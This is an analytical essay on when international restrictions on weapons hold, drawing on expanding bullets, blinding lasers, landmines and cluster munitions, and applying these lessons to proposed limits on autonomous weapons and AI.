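# When Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Restricted: Timing, Conditions and the Record of Weapons Norms

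## What makes a restriction on a weapon hold

Arms control is how states limit the weapons they develop, make, own, sell or use. The limits range from treaties with inspectors to unwritten understandings. States have tried to restrict crossbows, submarines, poison gas, nuclear warheads and lasers, with results from near-complete restraint to none. More recently, diplomats, campaigners and researchers have asked whether the same tools could restrain artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that pick their own targets, in software that advises on nuclear launch, and in the most capable general-purpose systems.

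Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control the exception rather than the rule, because it requires states to trust each other while they are arming against each other. The two analysts, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, count an agreement as a success only if it restrains what states do. They also recognize partial success, since a rule with a few violators, or one that held for a time and then collapsed, may still have spared people harm.

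A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do, whether or not it is written into law. A taboo is a norm so strong that officials rule out breaking it without weighing the consequences. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. A campaign is an organised effort, usually by charities and sympathetic governments, to establish a norm or a treaty. A treaty and a working norm can each exist without the other. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs with no agreement on the subject. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether states keep it.

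Restrictions also apply at different stages, from a weapon's development to its use. Some target development, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by trying to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Others ban production and possession, cap the number of weapons a state may hold, or block transfers to other countries. Still others govern only use in war. Inspectors can look for breaches of a possession ban in peacetime, but a breach of a ban on use comes to light only after somebody has fired the weapon, when the pressure to retaliate in kind is greatest.

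### How a norm forms

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of where norms come from, a life cycle with three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, people or groups convinced that something must change, use existing organisations as a platform and try to persuade governments one at a time. The first governments to adopt the norm mostly do so for domestic reasons. If enough states adopt it, a tipping point is reached and a "norm cascade" follows, in which governments join because other governments expect them to, even without domestic pressure. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so familiar that people stop arguing about it.

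*Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, criticises the article as tautological because it treats behaviour as evidence of a norm and then uses the norm to explain that behaviour. Researchers can partly address this weakness by looking for cases where a government gives up something valuable, such as a useful weapon, or where it wants to break a rule and feels obliged to offer strained denials.

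Much of an entrepreneur's work is framing, which means describing an issue so that an audience sees it as a particular kind of problem. An entrepreneur can present the same weapon to diplomats as a medical outrage, a danger to civilians or the start of a ruinous arms race, and each description attracts different allies. A related technique, which the political scientist Richard Price called grafting, is to tie the proposed norm to one that people already accept. According to the research on weapons bans summarised in Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots*, humanitarian campaigns can change what governments want.

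Campaigners' choice of forum can also decide the outcome. The usual venue for disputes over particular weapons is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch (2022), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, blamed the lack of progress there on the absence of a common purpose, the consensus rule, missing deadlines and threats to inclusive participation. Willing states can instead negotiate their own treaty elsewhere. An essay from Uppsala University (2026) recommends this for autonomous weapons, with a fixed goal, a deadline, decisions by vote and participation by civil society, but acknowledges that the treaty would not at first bind the largest military powers.

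Leaving a blocked forum produces a treaty sooner but loses the members whose restraint matters most, which is a large concession. Crootof (2015), a legal scholar writing on autonomous weapons in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, argues that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. Whether states outside the treaty later follow its rules has to be checked case by case.

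### Desirability and feasibility

Even a well-run campaign can fail because of the weapon it targets. Scharre and Lamberth group the reasons into two categories.

A restriction's desirability is how much states want it. Each government weighs the weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which can come from the injuries it inflicts, its inability to spare civilians, the instability it brings to a crisis, or its threat to the political and social order. In other words, a state weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to keep it from its enemies. Military value matters most. States outlawed poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible.

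Once fighting starts, reciprocity sustains each side's desire for restraint, because each expects the other to answer a breach in kind. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other. Democracies showed some tendency to keep a treaty after an opponent had broken it, but he concluded that unilateral restraint is rare.

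Feasibility is how far a wanted restriction can work, and it has four parts.

- Clarity. States need to know exactly what the rule forbids. "No gas" is a line that two enemies can both find without talking to each other. Total bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon here and forbid it there.
- Ability to comply. Governments have imperfect control over their forces, and a rule that a lost pilot can break by accident is fragile.
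- Visible compliance. Each party must be able to see whether the others are keeping the bargain. Sometimes this takes inspectors; satellites and ordinary intelligence can also be enough.
- The number of states needed. Two superpowers can settle a matter that a hundred owners of a cheap weapon cannot.

A restriction's strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had very complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and governed what each side built in peacetime.

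Scharre and Lamberth built this scheme on two earlier lists. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015), a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, identified six traits of a weapon that lead states to accept or refuse regulation. Crootof asked a narrower question, what makes a ban both pass and work, and found eight factors.

| What matters | Watts | Crootof |
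|---|---|---|
| Military effectiveness | Weapons that reach protected targets or win wars resist regulation | Weapons of little use are easier to ban |
| Substitutes | – | States give up a weapon more readily if another does the same job |
| Injury | Wounds that field hospitals cannot easily treat invite regulation | Superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering |
| Harm to civilians | – | Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature |
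| Novelty | Mixed record | – |
| Deployment | Widely fielded weapons resist bans | – |
| Disruption of the existing order | The powerful try to ban such weapons and seldom succeed | – |
| Public opinion | Notoriety makes regulation easier | Advocacy helps but is far from decisive |
| Drafting | – | A narrow ban with a clear line |
| Earlier law | – | An existing rule helps, unless the weapon has since become more useful |
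| Membership | – | How many states join, and which ones |

The lists put effectiveness first, but it is also the factor that needs the most care. Watts explains the ban on chemical weapons by their marginal value in battle, while Crootof says they have proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the rule that states ban useless weapons. If two careful readers of the same history can disagree about how useful gas was, that rule rests partly on judgements made after the ban. Better evidence would be what a government believed about a weapon's value when it negotiated.

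Scharre and Lamberth argue that a weapon's disruptiveness, its threat to the established order, adds to its horror and so to the demand for control. Watts finds that disruptive weapons nearly always reach the battlefield anyway. Both can be right, because the demand comes from states with a position to lose, while their rivals hope to gain from the weapon. To hold, a restriction must also be desirable to those rivals.

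Crootof also puts little faith in campaigners' usual first argument, that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering. Advocates of nearly every ban have made this claim, so it does little by itself to explain why some bans succeeded and others failed. It has its effect indirectly, through public concern. Crootof doesn't weight her eight factors, and Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and even personalities can override all six of his. He adds that states sometimes accept limits on the use of a widely deployed weapon when they would refuse a ban. Together with Scharre and Lamberth's finding about total bans, this suggests that states often have the most trouble keeping, in war, the rules they found easiest to sign.

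### A small example: expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers designed an exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons, and by 1867 they had a version that burst on contact with soft tissue. Russia then proposed that all countries renounce it. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams in wars among its parties, which eventually numbered nineteen.

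Three decades later Britain began making a different bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, because the small bullets of its new rifle often failed to stop an attacker. The makers left the tip exposed, or cut the hard jacket, so that the soft lead core spread on impact and tore a much larger wound. When critics in Parliament objected in 1898, the government replied that the bullet did not explode, so it broke no rule. It had more trouble answering the charge that the bullet violated the spirit of the 1868 rule. The government probably would not have argued that the bullet was legal if it had no norm to worry about.

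At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, most states supported a declaration against "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". Britain, with American support, tried to prevent it. Watts recounts that the British said they needed such bullets against what they called fanatical resistance in the colonies, and that both delegations predicted armies would move to larger calibres instead. The declaration passed, and Britain joined it in 1907. The United States has never joined, though it has indicated that it would apply the rule in wars between states.

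States found the ban desirable partly out of self-interest. The declaration covered only wars among its parties, and it lapsed if a non-party entered the fighting. Britain could therefore accept it and go on using the bullet in colonial campaigns, which Watts thinks probably explains the ratification. This left the people most likely to be shot with a dum-dum unprotected. Some of the ban's supporters were also happy to take an advantage away from Britain. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* holds that successful arms control generally combines the interests of states with humanitarian aims, and the ban on expanding bullets fits that pattern. The argument about calibres also weakens the position of those who made it, because if a bigger bullet would do the same work, the expanding one was dispensable, which is Crootof's condition about substitutes.

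Horror at the wounds contributed to the 1899 restriction on expanding bullets, but it was selective. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, notes that before the mid-nineteenth century bullets were commonly soft lead and also deformed on impact, so armies had inflicted such wounds for generations. By 1899 they had harder bullets for comparison and an earlier declaration on which to base the new one.

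The restriction was highly feasible. It concerned one physical property of ammunition, which a government controls by deciding what ammunition to issue. The declaration has no inspectors, but captured cartridges and surgeons' reports would expose violations. Most of the great powers of Europe, the parties that mattered, joined.

The ban on expanding bullets has lasted, though it has weakened somewhat. Watts judges compliance relatively strong, and the statute of the International Criminal Court lists their use as a war crime. Lawyers now argue for exceptions, for instance in hostage rescues, where a bullet that stays inside its target may spare the person behind. Police forces routinely use expanding bullets for the same reason. Finabel also points to newer bullets that cause comparable wounds by other means, which leaves the scope of the ban open to dispute.

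The older declaration has fared worse. Small exploding rounds are now common in machine guns and in the cannon of aircraft and vehicles, and many lawyers regard the 1868 text as obsolete, except perhaps for rounds designed to explode inside a person. The difference seems to be that armies later found an important use for exploding rounds, against vehicles and aircraft, that nobody had in view in 1868, while the new use for expanding bullets was in policing, outside the wars that the later declaration covers.

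### The timing problem

If a weapon's value can change that much after states sign an agreement, it matters when they try to restrict it. David Collingridge gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still control a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) quoted Collingridge in a discussion of autonomous weapons.

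A weapon is easier to restrict early in that no army depends on it yet, and no branch of the service has built careers and budgets around it. Watts finds that states have been fairly willing to restrict weapons they have not deployed. But states may not want to give up a weapon whose value they cannot yet estimate, and campaigners have no victims to show. They have to appeal to the harm done by an older weapon, as opponents of blinding lasers did with the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

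Drafters also misjudge how armies will use new weapons. The delegates of 1899 did so with aircraft and gas, though they foresaw that both would cause great suffering. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a preventive ban, one agreed before the weapon is in wide use, works better when it targets the weapon's purpose and leaves out technical details.

If states wait instead, they have film of the injuries, but the weapon is already in their arsenals and war plans. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz describes the same dilemma for technology in general, with collective-action problems hampering early intervention and lock-in constraining late intervention. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a Belfer Center seminar at Harvard, Justin Key Canfil asked why states so often build a technology first and ban it afterwards, when weapons research is costly and uncertain. One answer that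 fits the accounts above is that building a weapon shows a state what it would give up by banning it.

In a 2020 University of Oxford seminar, *Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of new weapons, divides a weapon's history into three stages: before it has been used in battle, while it is new and in limited use, and after long and wide use. In a separate blog post, Renic argues that the best chance to control autonomous weapons comes at the moment of "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version soon, because the danger is believable by then and dependence on the weapon has not set in. That moment is hard to recognize in practice, since governments have more than once regulated weapons that they wrongly thought were about to arrive. With AI, it may also be very short. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warned in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, in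 the summer of 2026, that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

There is a case for acting early even when the attempt looks likely to fail, if the rule is judged over decades. Even a weak or badly drafted rule brings a weapon within the reach of law, which gives later negotiators a precedent to cite and requires a government that wants the weapon to explain itself. The declaration of 1868 did not cover the dum-dum bullet, but it supplied the argument that delegates used against the dum-dum in 1899, and a later ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect can be traced back to it. In 1900, with Britain outside the 1899 declaration, an observer would have had little reason to expect it to last, but the rule did bind people later, despite the self-interested motives at the start.

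The argument is persuasive about bullets but too forgiving as a general standard. Given enough time, almost any success can be traced to some earlier failure, and the deaths in the meantime still count against that failure. Old rules also weaken, as the ban on exploding rounds did. The fair way to take the long view is to identify what each failed attempt left behind that someone later used.

None of this explains why a proposal can be ignored for years and then pass in months. The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the US federal government's agenda. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a striking new statistic. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often long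 before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window opens when the three meet, and people who have been waiting with a proposal try to push it through before attention moves on.

The St Petersburg Declaration fits this description well. The problem was a bullet that burst in flesh, the simple solution was mutual renunciation, and the politics came from a Russian government willing to convene the others, all within about a year. Kingdon was writing about one country, though. An international restriction needs the window to be open in several countries at once, or in every participating country under a consensus rule. His account also implies that an alarming event achieves little by itself. A warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable, helps those who already have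 a workable text and a government ready to propose it.

Taken together, these authors give a set of questions to put to any attempted restriction:

- How much did the states that had to give the weapon up believe it was worth, and did they have a substitute? (Watts on effectiveness, Crootof on substitutes)
- Who found it horrible or destabilising, and through what framing? (Scharre and Lamberth; Finnemore and Sikkink on framing)
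- Could everyone tell what the rule forbade? (Crootof; Scharre and Lamberth)
- Were states able to comply, and could rivals see whether they did and answer a breach in kind? (Scharre and Lamberth)
- Which states were indispensable, and did the forum let any of them block the result? (Crootof on membership, Human Rights Watch on the forum)
- How far had armies come to rely on the weapon when the attempt began? (Watts on deployment, Collingridge on timing)
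- Was there an accepted norm to build on? (Price on grafting, Crootof on earlier law)
- Did a recognised problem, a finished proposal and favourable politics coincide? (Kingdon)

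## Blinding laser weapons: a ban before wide use

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. A similar beam can destroy a human eye in a fraction of a second, because the eye focuses the light onto the retina. In October 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had them in wide service.

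The two fullest accounts come from people who wanted the ban. Doswald-Beck, who wrote *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), was an ICRC lawyer who took part in the talks. Peters, who wrote *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), attended them as a consultant for Human Rights Watch.

### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, an article in the trade magazine Laser Focus World. Government experts then discussed lasers at two ICRC conferences, in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, under the heading "future weapons". They had little information, and some thought such lasers unlikely in the near future. Rosert and Sauer point out that the heading made the subject seem less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. Meanwhile, in 1975 and 1976, American companies won contracts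 to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters.

Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference. Their draft resolution suggested that using lasers to blind people might already be illegal because it causes unnecessary suffering. A few governments with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought the subject was science fiction. The conference merely asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

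The ICRC then searched military journals, found evidence that the weapons were real, and convened four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. Participants at the first discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture such lasers and whether they would blind people. At the second, laser and eye specialists examined the technical and medical evidence. Surgeons and psychiatrists at the third compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents had argued that it was no worse. At the last, 37 officials from 22 countries took part in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether the law already forbade blinding lasers, but a large majority favoured adding a protocol to the CCW.

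Governments could support a new protocol for opposite legal reasons. At the 1995 negotiations, India argued for one on the grounds that blinding was already illegal, and Argentina on the grounds that no treaty covered it.

In 1993 France requested a review conference of the CCW to tighten the rules on landmines. Swedish diplomats pressed until the mandate also mentioned "future Protocols", which left room for one on lasers without mentioning them. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. The conference was likely to require consensus, which would let the United States block the protocol alone.

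That spring Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet advertised that the laser could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. According to Doswald-Beck, these two products helped the campaign because ministries could no longer believe that the weapons were far off or that only a few armies would have them.

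The United States reversed its position in a few months. In February, President Clinton told members of Congress that talks on lasers would distract from landmines. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, supporting a ban. On 31 August the military nonetheless signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units. The next day Perry renounced lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and backed the negotiations. On 5 October, as delegates in Vienna were settling the text, his deputy cancelled the LCMS. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October.

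### The reply to "better blind than kill"

The humanitarian case against blinding lasers was hard to make because the weapons did not kill and soldiers could aim them only at other soldiers. Doswald-Beck found that many officials readily accepted limits to protect civilians but struggled with the idea of limits on the harm soldiers could do to each other in combat. In 1988, US Army lawyers had concluded that blinding an enemy was lawful and more humane than the injuries comparable weapons caused, adding that many war wounds last beyond the war.

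Peters answers on medical grounds that rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. A soldier with a destroyed retina never returns to duty, because surgeons cannot replace the eye and rehabilitation is of limited help. For most casualties, then, the alternative to blindness was a wound they would survive, often with a full recovery.

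This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a soldier whom a rifle would have killed might prefer to be blinded. The reply works only if armies would use lasers in addition to rifles, and there was some evidence that they would. A Pentagon consultant said the theory behind non-lethal weapons in the 1991 Gulf War was to stop the enemy and then destroy him with conventional weapons.

The ICRC also linked laser weapons to gas. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas on the cover. This was grafting in Price's sense, onto the best-known weapons norm. The earlier attempts had failed because officials found it hard to picture a laser rifle. The brochure drew attention to blindness, which everyone could picture and most people dread. Besides this fear, Rosert and Sauer identify two other arguments: the cruelty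 of the injury under the laws of war and the cost to societies of caring for blinded veterans.

Military audiences heard an argument that appealed more to their self-interest, that the weapon would spread. The ICRC told the review conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. That was a bold forecast about mass production, since each LCMS cost between $85,000 and $100,000. But American officers already had reason to worry. Soviet ships had pointed lasers at American aircraft, and the Marine Corps warned that Marines who looked at an enemy through binoculars now risked their sight. Experts at the 1991 meeting expected the rich countries' monopoly to last 20 or 30 years at most. *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum that Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard law clinic, credits this reasoning with convincing militaries that they would be safer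 if nobody had the weapon.

### A rule about what the designer intended

The ICRC had wanted to prohibit the act of blinding, with a text that began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Britain and the United States refused because their soldiers used laser rangefinders all the time and would sometimes hit an eye by accident, and both governments feared war crimes charges. Germany answered that delegates should worry about the victims of blinding before the people accused of it, but Britain and the United States largely got their way.

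The conference banned a type of weapon, defined by what it was designed to do. Article 1 covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether or not they have other uses in combat. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation had proposed the phrase "specifically designed". France took this to mean "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded delegates to spell out the American reading, under which blinding need only be one of the weapon's functions. Otherwise a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second use.

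| Laser | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind permanently | Use and transfer banned; production and possession are not |
| Rangefinder or target designator | Lawful, with feasible precautions against blinding |
| Dazzler, designed to blind for a short time | Lawful |
| Laser aimed at cameras and sensors | Lawful |
| Laser aimed at binoculars | Disputed |
| Laser designed to kill | Outside the ban |

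Because the article regulates lasers by the intent of their design, it contains no wavelength or power limit that engineers could stay just below, and delegates did not have to negotiate one. The drawback is that intent cannot be determined from the hardware. The Pentagon maintained that the LCMS was meant for enemy optical equipment, regardless of its effect on the person using that equipment. Binoculars are the hardest case, because the beam passes through them without damaging them and enters the eye. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental, while Peters regards the clause on optical equipment as a serious loophole. Dazzlers raise a similar difficulty, because a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

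The protocol also has no inspectors. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. An Austrian proposal that would have obliged members to consult each other over compliance also lapsed for lack of time. In the United States, early enforcement of the rule came from domestic politics. Within three weeks of the protocol's adoption, a US Army lawyer wrote that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier. Two members of Congress protested, and Perry rejected the lawyer's reading in May 1996.

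### Why the opponent gave way

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, argues that the ban succeeded because states gave up little. They understood what the weapon could do, they kept every other military laser, and a dazzler could often serve the same purpose.

Evidence from the time of the decision suggests that blinding had little military value. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 1995 that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it, and Perry had found little enthusiasm for it among senior officers. The United States had by then spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. The weapons needed a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weakened the beam, and operators could not easily tell whether they had hit anyone.

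Still, Lodal was defending a policy already announced. Earlier Army studies had called these lasers "highly effective force multipliers", and the military was signing a production contract the day before Perry's statement. The low estimate of the weapon's value seems to have become official policy only after a review that campaigners did much to force. The existence of a substitute, the dazzler, helps to explain why the ban has been easy to keep, but it is a weaker explanation of why states accepted the ban in 1995. Crootof's example is the dazzlers that American troops used in Iraq years later, and the ICRC's experts had doubted that anyone could build a laser guaranteed only to dazzle.

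The cancellation of the LCMS is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. The Army could have called it a weapon against optics and kept it, and the American delegation had just helped to write a text that allowed this. A Pentagon spokesman instead cited the chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. Giving up more than the text required suggests that a norm influenced the decision, even if the programme had few supporters and was easy to give up.

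Rosert and Sauer stress that the ICRC won governments over with expertise, without mobilising the public or shaming anyone. This looks right for most states. The obstacle was their indifference, and the meetings supplied facts about a question that doctors and physicists could answer. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that the large media campaigns around the conference were about mines. The United States was different, because its officials already knew the facts about lasers better than anyone. They changed position after a published exposé and a letter from Congress, though this pressure was still far short of a mass movement.

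### How the ban has held, and how early it was

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 109 states had accepted it by April 2018. Norinco appeared to have taken its laser off the market by 1996. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the ban and no state had used such a laser in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch claimed that the weapons had never been produced, which overstates the record given the prototypes and the Chinese sales leaflet. Both claims are more than ten years old, and without inspections they rest on the absence of known cases.

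The ICRC called the blinding laser the first weapon since 1868 to be outlawed before deployment on the battlefield, in a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). This is nearly true, but British warships carried a laser sight in the early 1980s that could blind. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, also reported that the ICRC itself counted an American soldier, blinded in 1991 by a flash from an Iraqi bunker, among the first victims.

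The ban also came later than its reputation suggests, twenty years after the first American contracts and six weeks after the order for production. Sweden had proposed much the same ban in the 1970s and in 1986, when the weapon was further off, and failed. The proposal passed once the weapon was on sale but no army yet depended on it, which is close to the moment of "viability" that Renic recommends. A ban can evidently pass without a long list of victims if campaigners can cite the victims of an older weapon and show that the new one is already on sale.

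### The favourite precedent for limits on AI

When Human Rights Watch first called for a treaty against autonomous weapons in November 2012, its arms director cited the ban on blinding lasers as an example, as IPS's *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012) shows. Advocates return to it partly because few other weapons have been successfully banned before wide use. The example also counters the fear that a ban will hold back a useful technology, since lasers went on to guide weapons and correct eyesight without interference from Protocol IV. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), lawyer Natalie Nunn calls for the same design for autonomous weapons, with a narrow early ban on systems that choose and attack people without meaningful human control, and rules for the rest.

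The ban's design would be hard to copy for AI. A rule about intent suits a capability that somebody has to build on purpose, but it would catch much less if the capability emerged unplanned in a general-purpose AI system. Rosert and Sauer also argue that autonomy is a function that can be added to almost any weapon, and that it leaves no characteristic wound for campaigners to point to, as they could with blindness.

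Crootof combined her list of conditions for a successful ban with Watts's and found that only one of the twelve conditions, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The largest difference between the two cases is that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, which blinding lasers would not have done. Human Rights Watch concedes this but treats it as a reason for urgency. It is a good reason to want a ban, but it also makes the states developing autonomous weapons less likely to accept one.

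## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans after mass civilian harm

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines until a farmer or a child disturbs them. Armies had been laying mines since the nineteenth century and used them extensively in the Second World War, whereas governments banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them. Most of the world's states have renounced antipersonnel mines under a 1997 treaty, even though a campaign against them had little chance by Watts's rule that widely fielded weapons resist bans. More than half have renounced cluster munitions under a 2008 treaty.

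### How mines lost their respectability

Critics called the first mines barbarous and cowardly, but armies gradually accepted them. According to Project Ploughshares, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt only with who should clear mines after a war. The CCW's protocol on mines, agreed in 1980, restricted their use without banning them. Few states joined it, and compliance was poor.

Rosert and Sauer identify three beliefs that a campaign had to overturn: that mines were lawful, that their defensive role made them legitimate, and that armies could not do without them. Campaigners began by drawing attention to the injuries mines caused. Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children, three small organisations with field experience, issued the first appeals and reports. The ICRC and others then published figures from field hospitals. Before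 that, nobody had known how many people mines were injuring, or in how many countries. The figures were anonymous, so campaigners paired them with photographs and stories of amputees.

They also added up the costs. Someone had to pay to clear the mines, and farmers could not work the land until that was done. Families and health services had to care for survivors for decades, and many survivors could no longer earn a living.

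Campaigners also compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, arguing that both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control. The comparison sounds strained, because it takes a great many mines to threaten a population, but it changed what governments had to discuss. If mines belonged in the same class as nerve gas, governments had to ban them entirely rather than set rules for using them carefully. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, add that the campaign's leaders tied their case to two accepted principles of the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain.

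Some of this evidence was open to dispute. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the likeliest victims of mines "despite data to the contrary". Later figures support the campaigners' claim, with civilians making up at least 84 per cent of the casualties recorded in 2025. However, that count also includes people hurt by other explosives left over from war.

The studies of military value matter more, because military value is the usual reason bans fail. Rosert and Sauer write that these studies "disproved" the usefulness of mines by showing that they had limited value in attack and a negligible effect on how wars ended. That is too strong, because armies lay mines largely to defend ground, and a mine can delay an invader without deciding the war. Horowitz and Macdonald argue more carefully that by the 1990s newer technologies were better than mines at protecting borders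 and slowing troops, and that the armed forces of the major powers no longer thought mines necessary. The United States argued for one possible exception, the Korean Peninsula. The newer technologies meet Crootof's condition about substitutes, but only for an army that can afford them and does not expect an invasion.

### From state security to human security

The end of the Cold War helped the campaign. Until then, arms control had mostly meant agreements between Washington and Moscow to make a surprise attack or an accidental war less likely. In the 1990s diplomats and scholars began to speak of "human security", the idea that policy should protect individual people as well as states. From this perspective, a mine that helped a state defend its border was still a danger to whoever lived there, regardless of which army had laid it or why.

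Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. By 1996, led by the American activist Jody Williams, it had grown to 600 organisations in more than 40 countries. The ICRC took an active part in a public campaign for the first time, while continuing its usual discreet diplomacy. Princess Diana visited partly cleared minefields in Angola and Bosnia. The campaign published lists of which governments supported a ban and which opposed it, a far more public approach than the expert meetings that had prepared the laser ban.

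Several governments acted against landmines before a treaty existed. The United States suspended exports of mines, and in 1994 President Clinton called for their "eventual elimination". Belgium passed the first national ban. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle predicts such early adopters, and the example these governments set made it harder for others to claim that a ban was unrealistic.

### A treaty outside the CCW

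The CCW review conference that adopted the laser ban in 1995 was also supposed to deal with mines, but it continued into 1996 without agreeing to ban them. The United States, Russia and China led the talks, which needed consensus. The amended protocol of 1996 set different rules for antipersonnel and anti-tank mines, and for "dumb" mines and "smart" ones, which destroy or disarm themselves after a time. Scharre and Lamberth found that complicated rules like these are hard to keep in war.

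At the talks, campaigners addressed delegates, submitted papers and lobbied diplomats. Because the result was weak, sympathetic governments decided to try another forum. In 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, announced a separate negotiation, which became known as the Ottawa process.

Its rules reversed those of the CCW. The goal of a ban was fixed in advance, and only governments that explicitly supported it had full voting rights. Other governments could attend as observers, with the same standing as the charities. If delegates could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. A government that disliked the ban could therefore accept the majority's terms or observe, but it could not block the treaty. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text.

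Governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, after 14 months of negotiations. It forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. It is much broader than the laser protocol, which does not restrict production or possession. Horowitz and Macdonald note that governments could agree on the ban before they agreed on a definition because everyone had a fair idea of what a mine was. The negotiations moved quickly partly because of the voting rules and partly because they left out the governments that were hardest to persuade.

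The cluster munitions treaty followed the same route a decade later. Campaigners called cluster munitions "de facto landmines", borrowing the stigma they had already attached to mines. When talks in the CCW failed, Norway led willing states through conferences in Oslo, Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and delegates adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States warned that leaving the UN forum would weaken humanitarian law, and it stayed away, as did Russia and China. But France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which Project Ploughshares counts among the biggest users, producers and stockpilers, took part. Supporters of moving negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW have these two treaties in mind.

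### The two treaties in numbers

The figures below come from the campaigns' monitoring reports for 2026, as reported in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* and Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*. Casualties include the dead and the injured.

| | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) |
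|---|---|---|
| States bound | 162 | 112 |
| States that have left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |
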